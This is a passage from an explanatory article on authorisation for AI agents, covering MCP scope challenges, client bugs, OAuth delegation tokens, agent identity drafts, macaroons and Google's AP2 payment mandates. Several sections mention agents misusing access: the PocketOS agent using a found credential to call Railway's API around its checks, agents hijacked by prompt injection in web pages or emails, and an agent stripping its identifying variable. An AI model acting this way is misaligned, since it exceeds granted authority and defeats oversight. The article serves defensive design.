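MCP has some of what this requires. A server can interrupt a tool call with a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Because the answer comes through the client, the server has to trust that a person gave it. In a stricter variant, the server sends the user to a web page that the client cannot inspect, and must verify who opens it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the database company Supabase welcomed the new way of asking questions because its tools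 could then check with the user before running a query that deletes data. Railway could have used a similar check, but PocketOS's agent called Railway's ordinary API, which would have bypassed it.

### Servers outside the rules

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can accept every call, which may be reasonable for a public product catalogue. Anthropic's guide shows how one server can offer such a catalogue to everyone and return a 401 only when the agent requests a user's own orders.

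The rules also exclude many local servers. A host can start a server on the user's machine and exchange messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Under MCP, these servers should take credentials from the environment, typically from variables that the host sets when it starts the program, instead of following the authorisation procedure.

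This is reasonable because the channel connects only the host and the server, and a local program can work without a login page. But the credential is often an API key, and the service that issued it sets its permissions and lifetime. If the key lacks a permission, the host receives no `insufficient_scope` challenge from the local server, which may instead return an error as text for the model to interpret. If the key has more permissions than it needs, nothing in MCP limits them. A local server can also usually read the user's files. PocketOS's forgotten domain token would have been just as exposed on a machine where every remote MCP server followed the rules.

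### What clients did with the challenge

In practice, clients have often hidden or mishandled these challenges. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe reported on the forum of Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, that a tool call had failed because it lacked a write scope and that Cursor offered no way to grant it (*MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). The user had to log out completely and consent again. A Cursor staff member asked for an example server, because all the servers they used granted the account's full permissions.

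The user posted the server's 403 response, which included the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope `product_write`. The posted response has no commas between its parameters, although HTTP requires them. The server may therefore have been partly at fault, unless the commas were lost in copying. The thread doesn't include a fix. A later report, *Cursor Cloud Agents bug in OAuth scope handling* (2026), says that Cursor's cloud agents requested no scopes, even at the first login, while the desktop editor behaved correctly.

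Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a clearer record. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* lists these changes, all from 2026:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 2.1.49 | Added support for step-up |
| 26 March | 2.1.85 | Step-up no longer fails when the client holds a refresh token |
| 22 April | 2.1.118 | Asks for consent, where it had silently refreshed, if the challenge names a scope the token already has |
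| 13 May | 2.1.141 | Shows a 403 on connecting as "needs auth", no longer as "failed" |
| 29 June | 2.1.196 | Stops requesting every scope the authorization server offers when the MCP server names none |
| 9 July | 2.1.206 | No longer makes the user log in again after one failed refresh |

Several of these bugs involved confusing a refusal with a fault. In March and April, Claude Code could respond to a missing permission as if the token had expired, but refreshing the token could not supply the permission. Anthropic's release note for version 2.1.85 confirms the first fix for this. Until May, a server that required the user to log in could appear broken. The bug fixed in July was the reverse, in that a single failed refresh, which might have been caused by a temporary network problem, sent the user back to the login page.

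An MCP client that hasn't been told which scopes to request should request those listed by the MCP server. Until a bug was fixed in June, Claude Code instead used the authorization server's list, which can cover every service that relies on that server. As a result, it sometimes got no access at all. A bug report at GitLab, which hosts software projects, links failed logins from Claude to a client that requested every advertised scope.

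According to Anthropic's guide for Claude's connectors, Claude responds to a 403 by combining the new scope with those the server advertised at the start, but it still does not reliably keep scopes from earlier step-ups. Anthropic therefore advises servers to repeat any permission the user still needs, in line with the November 2025 version, which the guide cites. If a server follows the July version and lists only the missing scope, a Claude user may lose a permission granted earlier and be prompted for it again.

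For clients like this, WunderGraph added a setting to its own server that copies the scopes in the user's current token into each challenge. Soormally also reported the bug in the official TypeScript kit, where another developer had already proposed a fix. On the server side, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed that the same kit check each tool's scopes and send the 403 automatically. It dates from March and was still open when it cited the new rule on combining scopes. Without that support, developers have to write the check themselves and run it before the code that runs the tool, because the kit wraps any error raised in that code in a 200.

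According to a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, the documentation for OpenAI's app-building kit tells servers to put the `insufficient_scope` challenge inside the tool's result, marked as an error, instead of returning the HTTP 403 that MCP calls for. Claude would pass the text of such a result to the model and show no consent card. A developer who wants one server to work with both products has to detect which client is calling and refuse the request in the form that client supports.

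## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

MCP's rules restrict where a token works and what it permits, but they don't specify whose name goes in the log. If an agent uses a user's own token, the service records that the user acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), an article on a small security site, describes an agent that obeys instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at 2 a.m. The company's monitoring shows an employee with valid access running a permitted export. Nothing in the record shows that an agent was involved, and the service could not have applied a stricter rule to the agent than to the employee.

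An OAuth token can name the application that requested it, which helps identify an agent's requests if only agents use that application. But a code editor may send the programmer's requests and the agent's under the same identifier.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes how companies that use Amazon Web Services (AWS) can distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the same laptop. Coding agents usually identify themselves to the commands they start. Claude Code, for example, sets a variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. In Steele's design, the company's login service adds identifiers for the agent and its session to the token, and a new AWS feature copies them into the activity log. An administrator who finds a storage bucket missing can then trace the deletion to one session. The design depends on agents leaving the variable in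 place, but an agent that can run shell commands can remove it before starting a command.

### Impersonation and delegation

The general solution predates today's agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. The service cannot tell the agent from the user under impersonation, whereas in delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

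To get a delegation token, a program sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which represents the user, and an `actor_token`, which represents the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, issues a new token. If the program sends only a `subject_token`, the server can issue an impersonation token but not a delegation token.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of statements called claims. Suppose Maria's planning agent wants to read her calendar. The decoded token might look like this:

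```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "exp": 1796515200,
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example.com/planner" }
}
```

The first three claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time. The subject, `sub`, is Maria, and the actor, `act`, is her planner. Without the `act` claim, this would be an impersonation token, and it would identify only Maria to the calendar.

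The calendar can check the issuer's signature, the expiry time, the audience and the scope. It can also log both names and apply a rule to the pair, such as letting Maria delete appointments but not letting her planner delete them.

If this is a bearer token, the calendar cannot verify that the planner sent the request. The claims also don't prove that Maria approved this agent. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server decide whether the agent may act for her. Maria's original token can include an optional `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for her, and the authorization server can check this claim before issuing the new token.

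### When the agent hands work to a second agent

Suppose the planner asks a booking agent to reserve a meeting room. The booking agent exchanges the token it received for one that the room service accepts, and the authorization server records the extra step:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://rooms.example.com",
  "exp": 1796515260,
  "scope": "rooms.book",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
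  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agents.example.com/booker",
    "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example.com/planner" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and each deeper one identifies an earlier actor. The room service can therefore log the whole path from Maria to the planner to the booking agent. But when it decides whether to allow the booking, RFC 8693 requires it to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims, because earlier actors are "informational only". If the room service does not trust the planner, it cannot refuse the booking for that reason.

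The path may also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the nested entries have no signatures of their own. An attacker with two genuine delegation tokens might therefore combine their steps into a chain that never happened. Editing a finished token would break the issuer's signature, so the attack would need an authorization server that accepts the mismatched pieces and signs the result. The room service would then receive a false history with a valid signature.

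*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that RFC 8693 has no common rules for extending or validating a chain. It proposes six, which differ in how much of the chain a service sees and whether the service can verify it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF.

Many services never check `act`. Under the JWT standard, software must ignore claims it doesn't understand unless an application requires otherwise. A calendar service built without agents in mind will therefore accept Maria's delegation token, read `sub` and log only Maria, in effect treating it as an impersonation token. In another Internet-Draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards represent actors inconsistently and give servers no common way to signal that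 they support the claim. An authorization server therefore can't easily find out whether a service will use the agent's name. Darinor writes that most agent software still impersonates its users, but gives no figures.

### Asking the user to approve a particular agent

RFC 8693 covers the exchange of tokens but not the consent page. In May 2025 Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding the agent to the ordinary OAuth login. By August the draft had a second author and new names for its parameters. In that version, by Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) (Thilina is Senarath's first name), the exchange works like this:

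1. The application sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a `requested_actor` parameter, which names the agent.
2. The user logs in and approves the application, the agent and the scopes.
3. The authorization server returns a code tied to that user, application and agent.
4. The code goes back to the authorization server with an `actor_token`, which proves the agent's identity.
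5. The authorization server checks that this is the agent the user approved, and issues a token with the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`.

A separate claim identifies the application, so a service can distinguish two agents that run in the same host. An attacker who intercepts the code also needs the agent's token to use it. A service can also start the process by challenging a request, much as an MCP server does when a scope is missing.

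In the May version of the draft, the authorization server "may" display a consent page, and the page "should" identify the agent, so a server could follow both rules without ever asking the user about the agent. The draft does not specify how the agent gets the token that proves its identity.

Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, so the August version lapsed in February 2026. Only a later revision would have kept the proposal active. Its main idea, a token with the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, reappears in a larger proposal from July 2026.

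### Where an agent's own identity comes from

An agent must be able to prove its identity before a token can name it. Storing a password in a file for this purpose would recreate the problem at PocketOS, where an agent found a credential meant for something else. Large companies already avoid this problem in their own software by using workload identity. A workload is a running process, container or service.

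The best-known system is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Software on the company's machines checks the properties of a running process and issues it a short-lived certificate or JWT. The process can then prove its identity without a long-lived secret, and the company can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, SPIFFE authenticates the container and not its contents. A planner that has just read a malicious email therefore still gets a valid certificate.

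*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. Its proposal, AIMS (AI Identity Management System), combines workload identity with OAuth and adds no new protocol. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the first version, from March, gave each agent exactly one identifier and called static API keys an antipattern. That headline overstates the draft's authority, because in March it was only a submission by its authors. WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity, has since adopted the draft.

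Workload identity is harder to use between companies. Suppose a business runs hundreds of agents on an AI company's platform, and each needs access to an outside project tracker. Normally an administrator would have to set up every agent at the tracker. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), written with engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto Security, proposes that the administrator instead configure the tracker's authorization server once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a statement naming one agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The authorization server doesn't reject an agent merely because it is new, but the server's own policy still determines what the agent can do. The server has to trust the platform to name the right agent, so anyone who stole the platform's signing key could pose as any of its agents.

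This grant gives the agent access in its own name, which suits a program that tidies a shared project board every night. It does not cover an agent reading Maria's calendar for her, because Campbell et al. leave acting for a user out of scope. They do intend the grant to work with delegation systems in which the agent is the actor.

According to the November version, the design is exploratory, and no one has shipped it or committed to it. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 9 December that Anthropic had enabled beta support for the grant. Developers may therefore come to depend on the grant before the IETF decides whether to adopt it.

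### Carrying proof of consent

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps `sub` and `act` and adds to the token a policy that states what the agent may do and a record of the user's consent. In its example, the user sees the text "Add items under $50 to cart" and clicks a button to confirm. The authorization server signs a record of the text, the click and the time, so the shop can check what the user approved as well as who approved it.

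When one agent passes work to another, the delegating agent and the authorization server both sign that step. This addresses the unsigned history in RFC 8693, but it makes the token larger and reveals more about the user's agents.

Under the framework, a service that refuses a request can return a structured error with the policy and limits the request needs, which the agent can use to prepare a better one. The authorization server can then send the user to a consent page while the agent waits. If the user declines, the agent receives `access_denied`. The structured error is more useful than a bare 403, but the agent still writes the request for its own authority, so the user has to read it carefully.

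The framework document by Liu and colleagues defines no new protocol mechanisms, as they say, but four of the framework's six components come from companion drafts developed alongside it. A company that adopted the whole framework would have to implement those drafts too.

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, where users reach an agent by phone or text message and can't log in through a browser. The agent collects personal details in conversation and uses them to get an access token with limited scopes. The main danger is that the language model will make up a detail and get access to somebody else's account, and *AAuth* treats preventing this as a central requirement.

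### An AAuth without the `act` claim

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a different proposal with the same name, gives every running copy of an agent its own identifier and signing key. An agent provider vouches for the key, and the agent signs every request with it, so a stolen token is useless without the key. An agent can also call a service for the first time without registering first.

The main addition is a person server, which the user chooses to represent them to every service. If the planner needs to book a park, the park's website returns a signed description of the access required. The planner sends this to Maria's person server and explains why it needs the access. Maria can question the planner before she decides whether to grant it. Chen and colleagues complained that OAuth gave the user in their picnic example no way to do this.

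Maria may take hours to answer. The planner checks back periodically, and if the website's description expires in the meantime, it gets a new one and resubmits the request. The person server stores Maria's decision and applies it without asking her again. The planner can then resume the booking with only the permission she gave.

Earlier versions of AAuth recorded the chain of agents in an `act` claim. Hardt removed the claim, arguing that the service can already identify the caller from the signature on the request. The service has no relationship with agents further up the chain and cannot evaluate them, and naming them reveals which tools the user has. The person server keeps the full record instead.

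In Hardt's design, when the person server is involved, the tokens that the service reads name the user but not the agent, although they are still tied to the agent's key. This lets Maria switch to another company's agent without losing her history at the service, and it stops the service from favouring one company's agents. But the service also can't forbid a particular agent to delete appointments, and its log doesn't name the agent that acted, so an investigator would need the person server's records to identify the agent.

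That may be a reasonable tradeoff for privacy. After an IETF meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why services want to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people behind them. A company investigating its own employees' agents has good reason to see every name in the chain, and much more reason than a shop selling Maria a pair of shoes.

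### Extending OAuth or starting again

Of the documents discussed here, only RFC 8693 is a standard. An individual draft has no formal standing. Adoption means a working group has taken on a draft, and the group may still change or abandon it.

| Proposal | Main change | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of draft | Names the agent in the consent request | Individual draft; August 2025 version lapsed |
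| AIMS | Combines workload identity with OAuth | Adopted by the WIMSE group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Gives an agent access in its own name | Individual draft, valid to May 2027; beta support at Anthropic |
| Integration Framework | Adds policy, proof of consent and signed delegation steps | Individual draft, valid to January 2027 |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Grants access through a phone or text conversation | Individual draft, expired April 2026 |
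| Hardt's AAuth | Replaces bearer tokens with signed requests and adds a person server | Individual draft, valid to March 2027 |

Flanagan (2026) says in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Hardt's proposal is now also an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

The best argument for extending OAuth is that it is already widely used. Kasselman and colleagues build on existing standards, so a company can add agents to login systems it already runs and understands. A new protocol needs new software at the agent provider, the user's person server and the service, and it has little value until enough of them adopt it. The groups extending OAuth also overlap. Aaron Parecki of Okta, for example, is an author of AIMS, the Workload Authorization Grant and the Integration Framework, so these proposals are probably better seen as parts of one programme than as rivals.

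Hardt replies that extensions would have to change OAuth's basic assumptions. OAuth is designed for clients that register with each authorization server, and that server usually acts for the service. Nobody acts for the user across all the services an agent visits. Hardt expects an OAuth extended this way to be incompatible with existing systems anyway. AAuth is meant to make switching easier by letting each party adopt it separately. A service can start by checking signatures and keep its existing OAuth system behind the new one.

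Some of Hardt's objections have weakened. Hardt criticises MCP for relying on automatic registration, which gives a client a different identifier at each server. But MCP deprecated that method in July 2026 in favour of a document at a web address, which identifies the client software everywhere, though not each running copy. OAuth also has an optional way to tie a token to a key. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth group discussed another way to do this in September, based on the same kind of signed requests that AAuth uses.

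The person server is the stronger part of Hardt's case. An authorization server that handles only calendar requests can't detect that an agent has also emptied a mailbox and booked three hotels, but a person server could if the agent's requests went through it. The person server would also hold a lot of information about its user, and Hardt acknowledges that it would be a valuable target for attackers.

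The US standards agency, NIST, has concentrated on principles. Fisher (2026), writing with Ryan Galluzzo on NIST's cybersecurity blog, states the agency's general position in the subtitle of *Back to the Future*: "Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation". Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's cybersecurity centre had already published a concept paper on agent identity, and in February its AI centre began a wider initiative on agent standards. Otsuka and colleagues found five areas of focus in the concept paper but no guidance on implementation, so the paper would be little help to a developer choosing between OAuth and AAuth.

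### A valid token for an unwanted action

Even a perfect record of delegation cannot show that the user wanted a particular action. Suppose Maria lets her planner book meeting rooms, and a malicious email causes it to book the most expensive one for a month. The token names Maria and the planner, its signature is valid, and `rooms.book` covers the request. This is again the confused deputy problem, which *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes as an authorised agent being put to an unintended use.

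Dantuluri and Sundi compared existing standards against eight requirements for controlling agents whose models an attacker has taken over. By their reading, token exchange fully meets only the two requirements for a traceable chain of delegation and short-lived credentials. It partly meets the two for narrowing permissions and keeping an audit record. It does not protect against stolen tokens, replace old keys, notify other systems of a revocation, or ensure that something other than the model enforces the rules.

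They also built a broker, a program that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked second agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared a broad bearer token. The comparison favours the broker because the alternative had no controls, and both authors work for a company that sells such a system. Still, it shows how much narrow permissions can limit the damage. The agent needed the remaining actions for its task, and the broker can't detect whether the agent is using them as the user intended.

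Liu and colleagues' proof of consent comes closer to verifying the user's intent, because a service can compare the request with what the user saw. But an agent allowed to add items under $50 can still add a $49 item that the user doesn't want. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that no current technology closes.

Hardt argues that deciding whether to allow an agent's request takes judgement that fixed rules cannot replace. Hardt's example is a $10,000 flight for a weekend trip, which a scope for booking flights would allow. Under AAuth, the user can approve a "mission", a description of the task in ordinary language, and the person server compares each request with it. Either a person or an AI system acting for them can then decide whether to allow the request. The AI system might misread the mission or accept a false explanation from a hijacked agent.

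The person server can also monitor only the requests that reach it. An agent can run commands on its own machine without sending a request to the server, and Hardt accepts that AAuth cannot prevent this. The list of tools that a user approves for a mission therefore only records what the user agreed to, and the software that runs the agent has to enforce it.

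## Tokens that carry their own limits: macaroons and payment mandates

Under OAuth's token exchange, an agent that wants a narrower token for a helper has to request it from the authorization server. With a macaroon, the agent can narrow its own token without contacting anyone. A payment mandate similarly carries the conditions of a purchase, signed by the user, and the shop and the payment company check them before the payment goes through.

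### How a macaroon works

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a token for cloud services that its holder can restrict and pass on. Each restriction, called a caveat, is a condition such as `operation = read` that the service tests against a request.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon picks a random identifier and a secret key K, and computes a first signature from them. Each caveat then gets a signature of its own, with the previous signature as the key:

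```
s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, first caveat)
s2 = HMAC(s1, second caveat)
```

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature. A holder can add a caveat because the last signature is the key for computing the next signature. To remove a caveat, the holder would need the signature from before that caveat was added, which is no longer in the token.

When a request arrives, the service finds K from the identifier, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the macaroon's signature. It then tests the caveats, and all of them must be true, so a later caveat cannot undo an earlier one.

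### One file for ten minutes

Suppose it is 14:00 and Maria's planner holds a macaroon for her `/trips` folder, with one caveat and the signature s1. The planner wants a second agent to summarise one file in the folder, so it adds three caveats:

```
s2 = HMAC(s1, "file = /trips/lisbon.txt")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation = read")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 14:10")
```

The sub-agent receives the identifier, all four caveats and s4. It can read the file until 14:10. If it tries to save a change, the signature is valid but `operation = read` is false, so the file service refuses. To remove the time limit, it would have to supply s3, which it cannot compute from s4. It can add `operation = write`, but the service would then accept only a request that is both a read and a write, which is impossible.

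The planner did all this without contacting the file service. Computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds on the server Birgisson and colleagues used, so an agent could make a new token for every small task.

The protection works only if the sub-agent cannot get the planner's own macaroon. If both agents run on one machine and the planner keeps its token where the sub-agent can read it, the sub-agent can use that token instead of its own, much as the agent at PocketOS did. A macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief who copies the sub-agent's token can read the file until 14:10. To prevent this, the planner could add a caveat that limits the token to one network address or requires the holder to prove it has a private key. Unlike nested `act` claims, a macaroon does not name the agents it has passed through.

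### Caveats that another service confirms

Birgisson and colleagues regard third-party caveats as their main innovation. A third-party caveat requires proof from a service other than the one that holds the data. For example, the planner might want the file to be readable only while Maria is logged in at her company's login service.

The planner creates a new key. It encrypts one copy for the login service, together with the condition to check, and another using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key, which the file service can recompute. The sub-agent takes the first copy to the login service. If Maria is logged in, the login service issues a second macaroon, signed with the new key and valid for perhaps a minute. The file service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to verify the second macaroon, so the two services need no relationship with each other.

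Before sending both macaroons, the sub-agent's software has to bind the second to the first. Otherwise, a dishonest service that received the second could reuse it to satisfy the same caveat elsewhere.

The same mechanism could require Maria's approval on her phone before an agent deletes anything, the kind of confirmation Crane wanted from Railway. The agent could not give that approval because it would not have the key.

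### Public keys and Biscuit

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K. If the file service shared K with a second service, the second service could also forge macaroons with any permissions.

Birgisson and colleagues sketch a public-key version that avoids this. A holder who wants to delegate creates a new key pair, signs a narrower certificate for the new public key, and hands over the certificate and the new private key. Any service can verify the chain of certificates with public keys, which can't be used to forge one. This version was slower. On the same server, an RSA signature took 458 microseconds and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000 microseconds.

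Biscuit, a later token format, also uses public keys and lets any holder narrow a token. It suits a company with many separate services, since each can check a token without holding a secret that could create one. Dantuluri and Sundi rate macaroons and Biscuit almost identically, with Biscuit slightly better on audit records. They judge that both fully support narrowing, a traceable chain of delegation, and enforcement outside the model, but only partly support revocation and protection against theft.

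Macaroons have been slow to come into common use. Madden (2024), in slides titled *Macaroons*, shows how to combine them with OAuth by writing a token's scope, audience and expiry time as caveats. But he also lists reasons not to use them. They have no standard, and he calls the library that most people treat as the standard "quirky, not widely liked".

### What agent developers have built on them

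*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent proposals, including CAPMAS and AIP. CAPMAS selects permissions according to the meaning of the task and puts them in macaroons. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular calls. If a model selects the permissions, it may select too many, and the signatures only guarantee that later agents cannot add more.

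Dantuluri and Sundi's broker signs its tokens with HMAC in the style of macaroons, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Unlike the planner in the folder example, its agents cannot narrow a token themselves and must request each new one from the broker. This loses the main convenience of macaroons, but it lets the broker keep track of every token and cancel one along with everything derived from it.

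*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) applies the idea to booking a holiday. A user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a signed token with a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a token for $1,500 and gives other agents tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport. Each token names the agent that may use it, and a booking service can require proof that the caller holds that agent's private key.

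The booking service also has to check that each token in the chain is narrower than the one before. This takes some knowledge of the subject, such as whether "Paris hotels" falls within "European travel". Macaroons don't require this comparison, because every caveat in the chain still applies.

But neither method limits the agents' combined spending. If Atlas gave each of the four agents a $1,500 token, each token would be narrower than Atlas's own, yet together the agents could spend $6,000. Somebody has to keep a running total outside the tokens.

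### Choosing the limits too early

Somebody has to choose a narrow token's limits before the agent has seen what the task involves, as with OAuth scopes. Zhou and Zhang list this as a basic difficulty of controlling agents.

In the folder example, `lisbon.txt` might refer to a hotel receipt in another file. The sub-agent cannot widen its own token, so it has to return to the planner. If the receipt is in `/trips`, the planner can make a second token at once. If it is somewhere else, the planner has to ask Maria. The planner can therefore correct a sub-agent's overly narrow limits without interrupting the user, unless the user's original grant was also too narrow.

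Subramanian and Sengupta reduce the problem by granting permission in two stages. At first the agents may only search and place holds on seats and rooms. Once the user has seen and approved the whole plan, Atlas replaces those tokens with ones that allow payment of exact amounts. The agents can explore without spending anything, but the user has to be available for the second stage.

The sub-agent also needs to know why a request failed. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the service forbids the request if any check fails. An expired time limit and a forbidden attempt to write could therefore look the same to the sub-agent, although the planner can fix the first by issuing a fresh token and the second may be a real refusal. But ordinary caveats are readable text, so the sub-agent's host can compare them with the request and report which one was false. It cannot do this for a third-party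 caveat, whose condition may be encrypted.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy". When an agent clicks instead, the shop cannot tell whether the user wanted the purchase.

The current version of AP2 is 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure login, says Google donated the protocol to it and added support for purchases while the user is away. Two of the alliance's working groups are now turning AP2 into a standard. Older articles, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, refer to an "intent mandate" and a "cart mandate", which version 0.2 has replaced.

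There is little sign that shoppers use AP2 yet. The project's sample agents imitate payment companies and move no money, and its documentation places fully delegated purchases "in the near future". The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents were already completing purchases for real people, but that the industry still had to establish open standards for proving consent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that shops, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, a technical body for card payments, is developing its own framework for doing so. AP2 may therefore become one of several standards, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026)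 advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to prevail.

### What the user signs

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do. AP2 has two kinds. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. The card network and the merchant's payment processor can also receive the Payment Mandate.

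If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a description of it. The user sees the final items and price and signs both mandates. AP2 calls these mandates closed because they apply to one particular purchase.

If the user will be away, there is no basket to approve yet, so the user signs open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key and conditions such as a list of acceptable products and a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable product, it signs the closed mandates with the matching private key and sends them with the open ones. A thief who copies an open mandate cannot use it without that key.

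In both cases the user approves the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a wallet app or a screen in the agent's own app. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids using a language model there, so the model can draft a mandate but cannot control how it is displayed to the user.

The trusted surface can sign the mandate with a key tied to a credential that the user holds, or the company that provides the agent can sign it with its own key after the user has agreed. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but a merchant then has to trust each agent company separately to have obtained consent.

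### A $199 pair of shoes

AP2's documentation includes sample data for a purchase made while the user is away. Suppose the user is Maria, who wants a particular pair of limited-edition shoes for no more than $200. She approves two open mandates with her fingerprint. The one for the payment looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
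      "currency": "USD", "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Demo Merchant"] }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The maximum is in cents, and the last two numbers make the mandate valid for one hour. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but elsewhere gives an example with a maximum of `100.50`, so developers have to be careful with the units. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let Maria's agent spend a hundred times what she approved.

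The purchase then runs like this:

1. The agent finds the shoes at $199. The merchant signs a description of the basket, with the item, the quantity and the price.
2. The agent computes a hash of that description, which is a short code that changes if any character in the description changes. It puts the same hash in both closed mandates and signs them.
3. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment token.
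4. The agent sends that token and the Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which checks the mandates and asks its payment processor to take the money.
5. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The hash binds the mandates to the contents of the basket. If the merchant's system swapped the shoes for another pair after the agent signed, the hash of the new basket would not match. A second hash links each closed mandate to the open one that Maria approved, so the agent cannot attach the closed mandate to a less restrictive open one from another day.

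| Who checks | What it receives | What it checks in this purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Payment Mandates | Signatures, the $200 limit, and that Maria allowed this shop |
| Merchant | Checkout Mandates and payment token | Signatures, the item and quantity, that Maria allowed this shop, and the hash of the current basket |
| Payment processor | Payment token with the Payment Mandates, and the hashes | That the token is for this basket |

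The merchant does not check the price limit. If another company processes its payments, the merchant doesn't need to see the limit either. This helps Maria, because a shop that knew she would pay $200 could raise its price to match. Each party must make its checks in ordinary code, even if a language model handles its conversations, and must reject any condition it doesn't recognise.

### When the price rises above the limit

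If the price rises to $209 before the agent reaches the checkout, the merchant signs a basket at the new price. The agent should then stop and tell Maria. If it signs a Payment Mandate for $209 anyway, the credential provider compares 20900 cents with the limit of 20000, returns an error and issues no payment token. If the price rises to $209 after the agent has signed for $199, the merchant must produce a new basket, which has a new hash. The agent's signed mandates no longer match the basket, and new ones would exceed the limit.

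AP2's documentation does not specify which error the agent should get. It could be `invalid_mandate`, a final error for a mandate that "fails to approve the requested action", or `unresolved_constraint`, for when the checking party cannot verify that the purchase meets the conditions. After an `unresolved_constraint` error, the merchant or credential provider can bring the user back to approve the actual basket. Maria would then see the shoes at $209 and decide whether she still wanted them.

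The second error is better for Maria because it works like step-up authorisation. The agent keeps the basket it has found, and only Maria can authorise the extra $9. With `invalid_mandate`, a cautious agent would abandon a purchase she might have approved. Neither error lets the agent raise the limit itself.

AP2's documentation recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish. This is hard to reconcile with one of its own examples, buying shoes when the price drops below $100, because that could take months and the mandate has to remain valid throughout.

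The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent can still make a poor purchase within the limit, so AP2 only caps the loss.

### Using the same mandate twice

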